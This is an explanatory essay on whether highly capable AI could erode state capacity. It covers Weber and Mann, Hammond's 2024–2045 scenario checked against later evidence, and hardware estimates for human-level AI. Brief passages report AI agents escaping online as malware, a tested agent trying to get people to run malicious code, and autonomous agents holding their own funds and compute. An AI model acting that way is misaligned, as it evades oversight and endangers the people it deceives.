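# Whether highly capable general AI could weaken the state, and what that assumes about computing power and control

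## What state capacity is and how general AI might reduce it

Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human intellectual work could weaken the state. They say that if such AI spreads to people and organisations that governments cannot control, governments will lose the practical ability to tax, regulate, police and defend.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, treat a state weakened by AI as one of two dangers, the other being a state that AI makes too strong. Hammond had already argued in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that AI would weaken the state. Others expect little change because states have some control over the electricity and chips that AI needs, and over the courts and markets that its owners need. The disagreement is partly about politics and partly about how much computing power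 general AI takes and who has it.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, such as raising taxes, enforcing law, providing services and defending its territory. Much of the thinking about it starts from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber (1919) argued in *Politics as a Vocation* that states have pursued too many different aims to be defined by them, so he defined the state by its means. In his view, a group of people is a state if those inside its borders largely accept its claim to be the only rightful source of force. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. For example, a shop's security guard can hold a thief until the police arrive because the law allows it.

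Few governments have fully met that standard. Dincecco and Wang (2022) call it a somewhat idealised endpoint in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*. They cite Afghanistan, whose government could not perform its main functions outside Kabul in the first two decades of this century, even with American military support.

Later work relies on a distinction that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone outside the state, and infrastructural power is their ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor had nearly unlimited despotic power but had trouble reaching subjects who lived far from the court. Leaders of modern democracies have less despotic power, since they cannot kill a rival or seize a rival's house, but more infrastructural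 power. Their tax offices can take income tax at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850. Most scholars now use "state capacity" to mean something close to infrastructural power.

Dincecco and Wang define state capacity as a state's ability to attain its intended policy goals. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so economists and political scientists use indirect measures, such as how much revenue a government raises, how accurately its census records people's ages, and how many post offices it had in each county in the nineteenth century. Hanson and Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021) divides capacity into three dimensions, the power to extract revenue, to coerce and to administer. Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) publishes their results for 1960 to 2015, which draw on 21 indicators of these powers.

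Tax revenue is the most common single measure of state capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, report that it ranges from close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe to under 10% in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa. But revenue can be low because a government prefers low taxes, not only because it lacks the capacity to collect more. A fall in revenue after the arrival of powerful AI would therefore not prove much until researchers had ruled out a change of policy.

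*The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) treats legal and fiscal capacity as the product of past investment, which limits the policies a government can choose today. For example, a finance minister cannot introduce a wealth tax next month if the country has no register of wealth. If AI changes what tax offices and courts have to deal with faster than governments can rebuild those institutions, the past investment loses much of its value.

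State capacity differs from size, legitimacy and democracy. A large government can be badly run. Weber described an American government that winning parties had staffed with 300,000 to 400,000 loyalists whose only qualification was service to the party, and he thought the resulting corruption and waste were unmatched elsewhere. Legitimacy, the belief of the governed that their rulers have a right to rule, makes people more willing to pay taxes, but a popular government may still not know who owns what land. Undemocratic states can also have high capacity. Mann placed Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union near the top of his scales for both administrative reach and leaders' freedom from restraint.

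### Absolute and relative loss

A government can lose capacity in absolute terms, when its institutions become less effective, or in relative terms, when they hold steady or improve but the people it governs improve their capabilities faster. Suppose a tax office buys AI that lets it check twice as many returns a year, while taxpayers buy AI that lets them route income through ten times as many shell companies. The office may well collect less tax than before, even though it has become better at its work.

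In this example, the taxpayers have reduced their legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a government can see and measure what it tries to govern. A relative loss in tools hardly matters for tasks that nobody resists, such as paying pensions. Taxing, policing and defence all meet resistance, so a relative loss in tools can make the state's results worse in absolute terms. The argument that AI will weaken the state is mostly about these contested tasks.

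The spread of literacy, as Mann describes it, is the best precedent for general AI reducing state capacity. Writing began inside the Mesopotamian state, where temple scribes used it to record property and debts. For a long time only officials could write, and writing helped to hold the first empires together. Then, around 1000 BC, alphabetic script and parchment made writing easier to learn, and traders, village priests and the small city-states of the Phoenicians and Greeks came to rival the empires. The empires could still write, but they had lost their advantage because others had learned to write too. Mann concluded that virtually no technique of power belongs inherently to the state.

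The same history also weakens the argument in two ways. First, states can take up techniques used elsewhere. The Soviet government took methods of accounting and surveillance that resembled those of Western capitalist firms and used them despotically. Second, the peoples who gained from the alphabet had states of their own, though these were generally smaller and less despotic. Mann knew of no society beyond a primitive level of development that had lasted long without a state. So the precedent supports the idea that particular governments can lose their lead when a technology spreads, but not that states in general disappear. AI also requires a chip and a power supply, whereas a literate trader needed little more than ink and something to write on.

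### The narrow corridor

Whether a weaker state would be a bad thing depends on where a country starts. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's word for the state, to describe three kinds of state. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. A despotic Leviathan is so strong that society cannot restrain it. Liberty survives in the corridor between them, under a shackled Leviathan, a capable state facing a society organised well enough to hold it to account. In an interview with Nick Spencer, Robinson gave China as an example of the despotic kind and Yemen and Lebanon as more or less the absent kind. He added that an election in Congo or Sierra Leone would not by itself create the shackled kind.

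The AI argument warns of an absent Leviathan. People can keep some order without a state through feuds, codes of honour and strict custom, but these arrangements do serious harm. Dincecco and Wang cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding of more than 500 deaths a year per 100,000 people in stateless societies, against about 10 homicides per 100,000 in the United States of the 1970s and 1980s. A modern country with a failing tax office would not become that violent overnight, but the comparison explains why writers who distrust governments may still fear a weak one.

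In their 2022 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson turned the theory into a mathematical model. The elite, meaning the people who control the state, invest in state capacity. Everyone else invests in the ability to organise, whether to vote as a bloc, strike, protest or fight. The two sides then compete to set policy, and the outcome depends partly on their capacities and partly on chance. Capacity is harder to build below a certain threshold than above it, so a side that starts well behind tends to stay there. Small early differences can therefore lead to a despotic state, as in Prussia, a weak one, as in Montenegro, or a balanced one, as in Switzerland. The balanced state ends up with the most capacity because pressure from society forces the elite to keep building, which an elite that already dominates has little reason to do. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the race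 in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* in which the runners stay where they are.

The model implies that the same change in power can have different effects in different countries. A development that strengthens the state can move a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one into despotism. By the same reasoning, AI that strengthens citizens could weaken a dictatorship's control or move a democracy towards disorder. AI in private hands would not automatically weaken the state, because in the corridor a stronger society tends to produce a stronger state. For the state to decline, society would have to gain so much power, or gain it so quickly, that officials could not respond. The paper's historical cases unfold over generations, so they give little idea of how quickly officials can respond.

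### The AI and hardware terms

General AI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people or better. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Bullock and colleagues require it to reach at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. For example, a single assistant could do a family's accounts, contest their parking fine and write the software for their shop.

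An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned, which are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Training, which produces the weights, happens once and costs a great deal. Running the model, also called inference, costs very little each time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download and keep. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and lets people use the model only through its own service or a partner's. ChatGPT's users, for example, use OpenAI's service and never receive the weights of the model behind it.

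Model weights differ from a film file in the equipment needed to use them. Almost any device can play a film, but a large model may need several AI chips. These processors, such as Nvidia's H100, are designed for training and running such models and cost far more than the chip in a home computer. A model also tends to give better answers when it can do more computing on each question, so the owner of a data centre can get better answers than a hobbyist with the same weights.

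People measure computing power, or compute, in chips or in arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures the number per second. A group with modest hardware could in principle complete a large training run by taking longer, but running a model at a useful speed requires enough FLOP/s at the time of use.

### Two routes to a weaker state

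AI could shift power away from governments in two ways. In the first, millions of non-state actors (individuals, firms, criminal groups and others outside a government's command) each have a capable model, and their activity becomes too extensive and too well disguised for officials to follow. Taken far enough, this leads to an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

The state could also weaken if a few companies hold the strongest AI and the government comes to depend on them. In Mann's account, feudal states had a similar dependence, governing through infrastructure that lords, clergy and towns owned and provided by contract. Weber thought the modern state began when monarchs took the means of administration, warfare and finance from their private owners. A government that rented the AI behind its tax office and army would return some of those means to private ownership.

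Mann also gives a reason to doubt that this would amount to much. General Motors, he wrote, rules the assembly of cars rather than the territory around Detroit. A company controls a function and sells it wherever it finds buyers, while a state makes binding rules for everyone inside a border. In his account, private powers became "mini-states" only where they took over political functions, such as administering justice or raising troops, from a state already too weak to perform them. An AI company could therefore gain a great deal of leverage over a government without replacing it. A government that kept control of such companies might even become stronger, since a few firms are easier to command than a million users, and the danger would then be the despotic Leviathan.

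Measures that reduce one of these risks to state capacity can increase the other. If governments confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, they slow its spread among the public but increase the companies' bargaining power. Publishing the model weights speeds that spread and reduces the companies' bargaining power.

### Five conditions

The argument for a weaker state rests on five conditions, which the cases in the following sections test:

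1. The AI is capable enough to do the work that power depends on, such as breaking into computers, hiding money or running an organisation.
2. It runs on hardware the state does not control.
3. Its weights and its training escape control. A leaked or published file is enough to use a model as it stands. To keep up with newer ones, people outside the state's reach must also be able to train them, perhaps through decentralised training, which links chips in many places over ordinary networks.
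4. Others adopt the AI faster than the state does.
5. Its users can get energy, materials and institutions, such as banks and courts, without the state's consent.

In the strong form of the argument, where private groups take over much of what governments do, the route through many people needs all five conditions. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time. However, they are not independent, because a model that works well on a small machine makes the second condition easier to meet, and probably the fourth as well. Milder forms of the argument need less. Fraud that police can't keep up with needs a capable model, slow police and, for the fifth condition, little more than electricity and the payment systems criminals already use.

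A few companies could weaken the state only if the first condition holds, along with a version of the fourth in which the companies understand and use their AI well before officials do. They don't need the third condition, because a company's leverage depends on keeping its weights to itself. A government with its own copy, or with a choice of rival suppliers, has much less reason to give in. The second and fifth conditions take a different form. A large data centre sits in a country's territory and uses its grid, and its owner needs courts to enforce contracts, so the company needs the state's consent. It would have to make the government so dependent on its services that officials no longer dared to seize the hardware or cut off the power.

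## Samuel Hammond's scenario of a government that falls behind

*AI and Leviathan*, by Samuel Hammond, chief economist at an American think tank, makes the fullest case that AI will erode the state. The Foundation for American Innovation published its three essays in August and September 2023. The third follows the United States from 2024 to about 2045 in what Hammond calls the default scenario. He extends the trend in AI and assumes that the American government changes little or not at all, so the forecast doesn't cover a government that reforms itself quickly. Hammond was later less cautious. In his "Ninety-five theses on AI", which Slackfeed's *20 March, 2025* (2025) reposts, he says that a very rapid rise in AI's abilities would probably bring state collapse or a change of regime even in the best case.

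### Why cheaper dealings could shrink a government

Hammond's premise comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because of transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that the other side delivers. Where these are high, hiring staff and telling them what to do is cheaper than buying what you need from others. Hammond's second essay applies the idea to governments. The people living near a factory could in principle own the air and sell the factory a right to pollute it, but thousands of neighbours cannot negotiate, so a government taxes the smoke. If AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) could bargain for every neighbour and check the factory's emissions, much of the reason for the tax would disappear.

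The premise is also consistent with a larger state, because cheap monitoring makes a large organisation easier to run. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and the telegraph reached different places at different times, which let the economists isolate the effect of better communication. They found that politicians' growing ability to monitor distant officials was an important cause of the bureaucracy's growth. AI would have the opposite effect only if it cut the cost of private dealings more than the cost of running an agency, or if agencies did not use it.

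Hammond gives two reasons to expect governments in liberal democracies to fall behind: private firms adopt AI much faster, and constitutions restrict governments more than firms. Suppose AI could detect lies from people's faces almost without error. The Fifth Amendment would still protect an accused American from having to give evidence against himself, but an employer could film a job interview and check it for lies. American law forbids employers to compel lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks secret recordings would make the ban unenforceable.

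In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. They predicted that the internet and encrypted money would let skilled people earn a living anywhere and keep their earnings out of governments' reach, so states would have to compete for them with low taxes. Remote work and digital currencies arrived, but Davidson and Rees-Mogg overestimated how readily people would leave family and friends for a lower tax bill, and many European governments still raise very large revenues. They also based the individual's bargaining power on scarce skills, which general AI would make abundant. In Hammond's scenario, people mostly stay where they are and buy substitutes for what the government provides.

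### New York's taxis

Hammond uses ride-sharing as a small-scale example. Cities used to license taxis partly because a passenger getting into a stranger's car could not judge the driver or the fare. Uber and Lyft replaced much of that protection with ratings, tracking and a price quoted in advance. According to Hammond, taxis' share of New York trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms.

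Hammond is right that ride-hailing apps took business from taxis, but wrong about how fast. Uber arrived in New York in 2011, and Transport Geography's *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City* puts the apps' share of for-hire trips at just over 50% by 2017 and 74% by 2019. Taxis still had about a quarter of the trips after eight years. By February 2026, the apps had recovered almost 99% of their pre-pandemic trips, but yellow taxis only 47%, according to Staten Islander's *NYC cab drivers who bought green taxis see fewest drivers ever* (2026). Together, the two sources imply that taxis now carry roughly one trip in seven.

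The claim about control is weaker. The apps did grow faster than the rules adapted at first, and the New York City Office of the Mayor's *For Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* says that their growth had "stressed the regulatory framework". Then in 2018 a local law let the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission limit the number of vehicles. The commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) counts 103,618 licensed vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019, and limits new licences to wheelchair-accessible ones. The commission has also set minimum pay for app drivers since 2019, and in 2025 it wrote new rules against the companies' practice of locking drivers out of the apps to get round the pay rules. The city now knows more about this part of the trade than it did before the apps, because the commission requires Uber and Lyft, but not other car services, to report what drivers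 earn, and gets its best location data on for-hire cars from their trips.

New York lost control of ride-sharing for about seven years, then was able to recover much of it because only two companies run the apps and both need the city's licence. If capable AI ran on millions of people's own computers, the city would have nobody comparable to license. Ride-sharing is therefore better evidence of what happens when a few companies hold a technology than when everyone does.

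### The scenario from 2024 to after 2040

For 2024 to 2027, Hammond expected AI to produce the vast majority of internet content, and AI agents to escape online and spread as malware. Once anyone can make convincing text, voices and software for almost nothing, people can't tell whom they are dealing with, so they lose trust and retreat to private channels that verify identity. Producing this material requires little hardware, because people can rent existing models or run smaller ones on ordinary servers. The malware is more demanding, because an agent that moves between hacked machines must either fit on them or keep calling a model hosted elsewhere, which that model's owner could switch off.

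For the next period, 2028 to 2031, Hammond borrows a forecast from the research group Epoch AI that developers will have enough computing power by 2029 to build, through scale alone, a model that people cannot tell from a human on most tasks. In his scenario, office jobs begin to disappear. AI lobbyists flood Congress with emails and with calls that imitate constituents' local accents, and hastily written bills fail to pass. But computing power is also at its most concentrated in these years. Shortages of energy and capital hold back new data centres, closed models pull further ahead of open ones, and the government imposes safety tests on the strongest models. Hammond also supposes that the largest models are easy to control, so the trouble that follows comes mostly from AI doing what people ask, rather than from rogue systems.

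In Hammond's scenario, the state begins to fail between 2032 and 2035 because its agencies and courts receive more work than they can handle. AI accountants complicate everyone's tax affairs, for example with convoluted partnerships, and the share of returns that the tax authority audits collapses. AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, which push civil and commercial disputes into private arbitration, where an AI judge can go through all the evidence and rule in an afternoon. New drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration, and patients turn to grey markets. Government inspectors still visit farms and workplaces in person, but consumers come to rely more on insurers and platforms that check safety automatically. Hammond compares the overload on agencies to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops responding. A later podcast summary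 from the research organisation Forethought lists such attacks on courts and regulators among his themes.

None of this requires people to own powerful computers. The AI accountant and lawyer could both run on a large company's service, and a government could order that company to keep records or refuse certain schemes. Hammond assumes the government won't, which is an assumption more about politics than about computing power. He has grounds for it in the United States, where he expects judicial review, the Senate filibuster, procurement rules and public-sector unions to delay reforms that other countries carry out. But private arbitration depends on the state more than he allows, because a winner whose opponent refuses to pay usually has to ask a court to enforce the award.

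In the late 2030s robots extend the change to physical work. Nursing, teaching and policing still take a lot of human labour, so their cost rises relative to everything else, and people who can afford it stop relying on the city. One neighbourhood buys drones and links up hundreds of cameras, and residents get an alert when a camera recognises a known burglar's walk. The federal government hands more of its administration to private contractors and can no longer build its own cloud computing. The scenario now assumes that the state is weakened because a few companies own the data centres, rather than by what millions of users do with AI, as in the early 2030s.

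In Hammond's scenario, exascale computers become commonplace after 2040. These perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s, about the speed of the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputer when he was writing. He expects chips to reach the Landauer limit, the least energy with which a conventional computer can erase one bit, and progress to continue from there through parallel computing and new components. At this point the safety regime of the previous decade breaks down. He does not describe how, but the reason is probably that too many places have powerful computers for a government to monitor. It can make developers submit their strongest models for testing while only a few sites can train or run them, but it cannot inspect every neighbourhood that has its own cluster of AI chips, as some richer neighbourhoods do in his scenario.

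In Hammond's scenario, deploying new AI still requires permission, but it comes from the private companies that run the networks instead of from governments. These companies refuse to carry traffic from users and algorithms they have not vetted. City governments abandon their charters and become company towns, which pay for security out of land rents. The towns scan every vehicle at a checkpoint and monitor wastewater for engineered pathogens. Militias and drug cartels threaten people outside the towns, and the army deals almost entirely with domestic threats. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), published by Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, a self-described classical liberal is intrigued by the possibility that AI could one day carry out enough of the state's core functions to allow new forms of civilisation.

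This last step is questionable because a government could use the same chokepoint. The cables run through its territory, and Hammond himself had forecast a global rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications between 2024 and 2027. The company towns raise a similar difficulty. American cities get their powers from state law, so a state legislature would have to agree to the change or be too weak to stop it. In the scenario, that weakness comes from the overload and contracting-out of the 2030s, not from widespread computing power, and is already present by 2040.

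### The forecasts for 2024 to 2027 against the record

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that sweeping stories about AI transforming institutions are more likely to mislead clever readers than to guide policy. The first period in Hammond's scenario is nearly over, so the scenario can be partly tested.

The forecast about synthetic content is the easiest to check, and so far it is wrong. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that pace it would reach only about 35% by the end of 2027.

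Old pages lower that figure, so new pages are a fairer test of Hammond's idea, and they come closer to it. The company Graphite found that AI wrote most of the text in 48% of new English-language articles within two years of ChatGPT's launch, but the share has stayed at about half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The Pew Research Center reported lower figures, with significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026 and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. Detection software makes mistakes on individual documents, according to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), and these studies count text on web pages but not video. Still, none of them found anything close to a "vast majority".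 Europol, the European Union's police agency, had a similar expectation to Hammond's. Its 2022 report expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Two other forecasts did better. Hammond correctly expected companies to start using language models in earnest. Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, wrote in 2025 that AI was integrating rapidly into complex industries. But he was wrong that AI would fit easily into old systems, since the same paper describes that work as complex and slow. His forecast that science would speed up has held in at least some fields. In drug discovery, for example, AI screens millions of compounds much faster than earlier methods.

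Hammond's forecast of escaped agents is undecided. In July 2026 an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing contacted real people online and tried to get them to run malicious code, according to Schneier on Security, the blog of the security specialist Bruce Schneier. This goes a long way towards what Hammond described but falls short of malware that spreads by itself. His forecast that open platforms would restrict access to keep out bots is also undecided. Websites have a motive to do so, because *Dream machine* (2026) cites a 2025 industry report in which bots accounted for 51% of web traffic. But roughly 80% of the bot traffic that the network company Cloudflare could classify came from crawlers gathering training data, which are a different problem from bots that pose as people. The remaining forecasts, such as an internet that splits along national lines or a society that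 feels "infinitely less legible", are undecided too and have a year left to run. Hammond gave no threshold for them, so almost any outcome could satisfy them.

The scenario's assumption that government hardly changes already looks too strict. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a model that the French government built to help Parliament consider amendments, and reports that 20% of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI. But an office can use AI and still be slow, so these examples are weak evidence of whether governments are keeping up.

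### A contest over legibility

Bullock and colleagues share Hammond's worry that AI could spread faster among private groups than within government, but they don't adopt his dates. They also worry about legitimacy, since hostile groups could use the same AI to manipulate opinion, undermine elections or coordinate an insurgency.

They mainly add that both sides gain tools, in what they call a "legibility arms race". A government can analyse payments and camera feeds as they come in, while the people it governs can use AI to set up intricate financial structures or invent identities. Even if nobody meant to conceal anything, billions of AI agents acting for their users might generate more activity than officials could review. Digital payments have already helped both sides. The move away from cash helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while Bitcoin opened new ways to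 launder money even though its transaction record is public.

Even if AI helps both sides equally, one can still gain an advantage. Suppose AI makes it 100 times cheaper to design a tax scheme and 100 times cheaper to investigate one. The tax office can now investigate 100 times as many schemes on the same budget. It falls behind only if the number of schemes grows more than 100-fold, which depends on how many people previously wanted one but could not afford it. Hammond's scenario requires this unmet demand to be very large.

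The 2025 paper even suggests the opposite for tax audits. America's tax authority audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because an old rule-based program can handle their simple returns. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to handle the complicated returns of the rich. The complexity that defeats the auditors in *AI and Leviathan* would then protect taxpayers less than it does today.

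### The case that AI strengthens the state

The opposite prediction is also based on a fall in the cost of monitoring. Police now mostly look through camera footage after someone has reported a crime, but an AI model could watch every camera all the time. Bullock and colleagues expect governments to enforce existing laws more strictly and to monitor things they used to ignore. At the extreme, they foresee "perfect enforcement", in which even minor offences reliably bring a penalty.

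Their example is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows at a stop sign without halting. It is illegal in the United States, but human drivers do it all the time at empty junctions and officers seldom mind. Tesla trained its driving software on human driving, so the software did it too. In 2022 the federal road-safety regulator made Tesla recall the software. Officials could never have stopped millions of human drivers from doing it, but they could see every rolling stop the software made.

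The equipment for gathering data is already on sale. Schneier on Security (2026) describes FalcoNet, a device that an Israeli company has supplied to the state of Texas. It imitates a mobile phone tower, so nearby phones connect to it whether or not their owners are suspects. It fits in a van or a backpack. Police forces that collect this much data need someone to go through it, and AI can do that work cheaply.

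A ruler also needs people to carry out orders, and their reluctance limits what a government can do. AI could remove that limit. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who doubts that checks and balances built up over centuries at human speed will hold against someone with a vast AI workforce. Bullock and colleagues argue that if AI runs government agencies and nobody deliberately spreads control over it, very few people will end up making the decisions.

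Governments have also been involved in AI from the start. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* points out that American public money paid for early research on neural networks and that leading AI companies now supply intelligence and defence agencies. The publisher is a libertarian institute that would presumably welcome a weaker state, so its fear of a stronger one deserves some weight. The article acknowledges that AI could also help citizens check budgets and follow legislation.

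Finally, danger tends to increase the demand for government. In his first essay, Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, they could line their walls, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. The third response requires a very powerful state. After nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States accepted a good deal of that kind of state power, and much of the surveillance outlasted the fear. Hammond has moved somewhat towards this view. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology interview, he says that AI strengthens the state and society at once, and that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable.

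### Gains and losses at the same time

The two predictions are compatible because detecting an offence is only the first step in enforcing a law. If cameras find fifty times as many offences and every defendant has an AI lawyer, courts receive far more cases and each is harder to decide, so better monitoring makes the overload worse. A government avoids this where it can impose a penalty automatically, as with a speeding fine, or build the rule into a product, as with Tesla's cars.

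That suggests AI should generally help governments most where they deal with physical conduct or a few identifiable companies, as in traffic, street crime and the regulation of large platforms. It should hurt them most where the rules let others decide how much work the government must do, as in lawsuits, appeals and tax planning. A city could fine every jaywalker while failing to bring a wealthy fraudster to trial. Governments could tighten those rules by capping filings or letting AI decide small claims. That would preserve the state's capacity, but citizens would lose some of their rights against it.

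Countries could also diverge. By the end of Hammond's scenario, the world contains police states, Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with digital governments modelled on Estonia's, and the strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours. Hammond therefore expects the state to survive, but he expects slow liberal governments, above all the American one, to lose ground. China tightened its control of the internet after watching the Arab revolts of 2011, and Hammond thinks any government that sees AI as a threat to its sovereignty will be tempted to clamp down, so a period of weakness could end in despotism.

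In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that authoritarian states are any safer. He compares AI to a market crash or drifting pollution, which no autocrat can stop at the border. He argues that law works by judging what persons do and punishing them, but an autonomous AI agent is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. He cites agents that operate through blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, and manage their own money and computing power. Such agents would be hard to prosecute, but they run on chips that belong to somebody, and a government that can find the chips can punish the owner or cut the power. How hard the chips are to find depends largely on how much hardware a capable model needs.

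## The estimate that human-level AI could run on one gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run it at human speed. Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of the cards by then, mostly to people who play games at home. He gave 85% odds that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run human-level AI at a fifth of human speed or better. If Byrnes is right, a government looking for the chips behind a dangerous AI would have to search houses, and he expects the technology to be "abundant and ungovernable" without something like totalitarian surveillance.

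The estimate is a forecast about future algorithms. Byrnes assumed that somebody had worked out how to build AI that invents new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, that the method was widely known, and that people had then spent three years making it more efficient. Matching von Neumann is a higher standard than general AI, and Byrnes was confident that it would take important new ideas. Today's language models therefore can't confirm or refute the estimate, though they show what a gaming card can run now.

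### Speed

Byrnes uses the human brain's computing as an upper limit on what human-level AI needs, because the brain already runs human-level intelligence and an equally good algorithm would need no more. Byrnes mostly rejects two other views. Some people expect AI to need far less computing than the brain, because evolution hardly selected our ancestors for writing code or doing physics. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, and thinks a mind no bigger than a crow's might outdo people at science if somebody designed it for science. Others expect AI to need far more computing than the brain for a long time, because programmers would have to reproduce mechanisms that evolution refined over a very long period.

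He took his method from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Brain cells signal to each other across connections called synapses, so the brain's speed in computer terms is roughly:

synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

Byrnes assumes the brain has 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. At one FLOP per signal, the brain does 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly less than the top of that range and about eight times the bottom.

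Byrnes calls 10^14 very conservative because it is the computation needed to imitate brain cells, and imitating a machine's parts takes much more work than doing the machine's job. In a December 2025 update, he gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose chip ran at about 3 megahertz. Home computers of the 1990s running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough, but a programmer struggled to reproduce the console perfectly on a machine running at 3,000 megahertz. By analogy, Byrnes would cut the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100, which would leave the card with nearly 99% of its speed to spare, but he admits that he offers no justification for that factor.

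### Memory

The AI must also fit in the card's memory. Byrnes estimated how much a person knows, starting from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into 100 GB and still contain about 100 times as much as any human knows about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. One person's knowledge of such things would then take up about 1 GB, or roughly 10^10 bits. He assigned this kind of knowledge to about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10^11 bits.

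One hundred billion bits is 12.5 GB, which Byrnes rounds to 10 GB. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, nearly twice what this estimate requires. It can read 1,000 GB per second, or all 12.5 GB about 80 times a second. Byrnes thinks that is plenty, since people seem to use only a little of what they know at any moment. For example, you may not think of a drawing from school until a friend mentions it.

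In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might take up 3 GB, and Peek knew phone books as well, so Byrnes raised his ceiling for human memory from 10 GB to 100 GB. He had also confused the information a brain uses with the memory it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence favours one. Byrnes left both of his probability estimates unchanged. He said he had already allowed for errors of this size and that researchers would have many ways around a shortage of memory.

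The corrections matter, even though the odds did not change. The 100 GB ceiling on what the brain stores is over four times what the graphics card can hold, though the brain may store less. A gaming computer could keep the rest in its ordinary memory, but that memory is slower to reach, so this would work only if most knowledge stays dormant most of the time.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, made a more serious objection in the comments. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell estimates that running a brain-sized network on such a card would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. A single mind thinking one thought at a time also needs about one byte from memory for every operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. The card can fetch only 10^12, so about 100 cards would be needed.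 Cannell thinks compressing the memory wouldn't help, because compact networks have to do more computing to get anything out.

Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to accomplish about ten times more per operation than the brain's language areas, although it is more compact. Cannell's arithmetic made them roughly equal. Byrnes and Cannell are partly estimating different things. Cannell's 100 cards would run something wired like a brain, while Byrnes means a program that does the brain's job in whatever way suits the chip, and nobody knows whether such a program exists. Byrnes lowered his odds a little after Cannell read a draft. If he is badly wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

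### Why other estimates are higher

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 was enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. The top of his range is 1,000 times higher than Byrnes's because he allows for ten times as many synapses and for up to 100 FLOP per signal, where Byrnes uses one.

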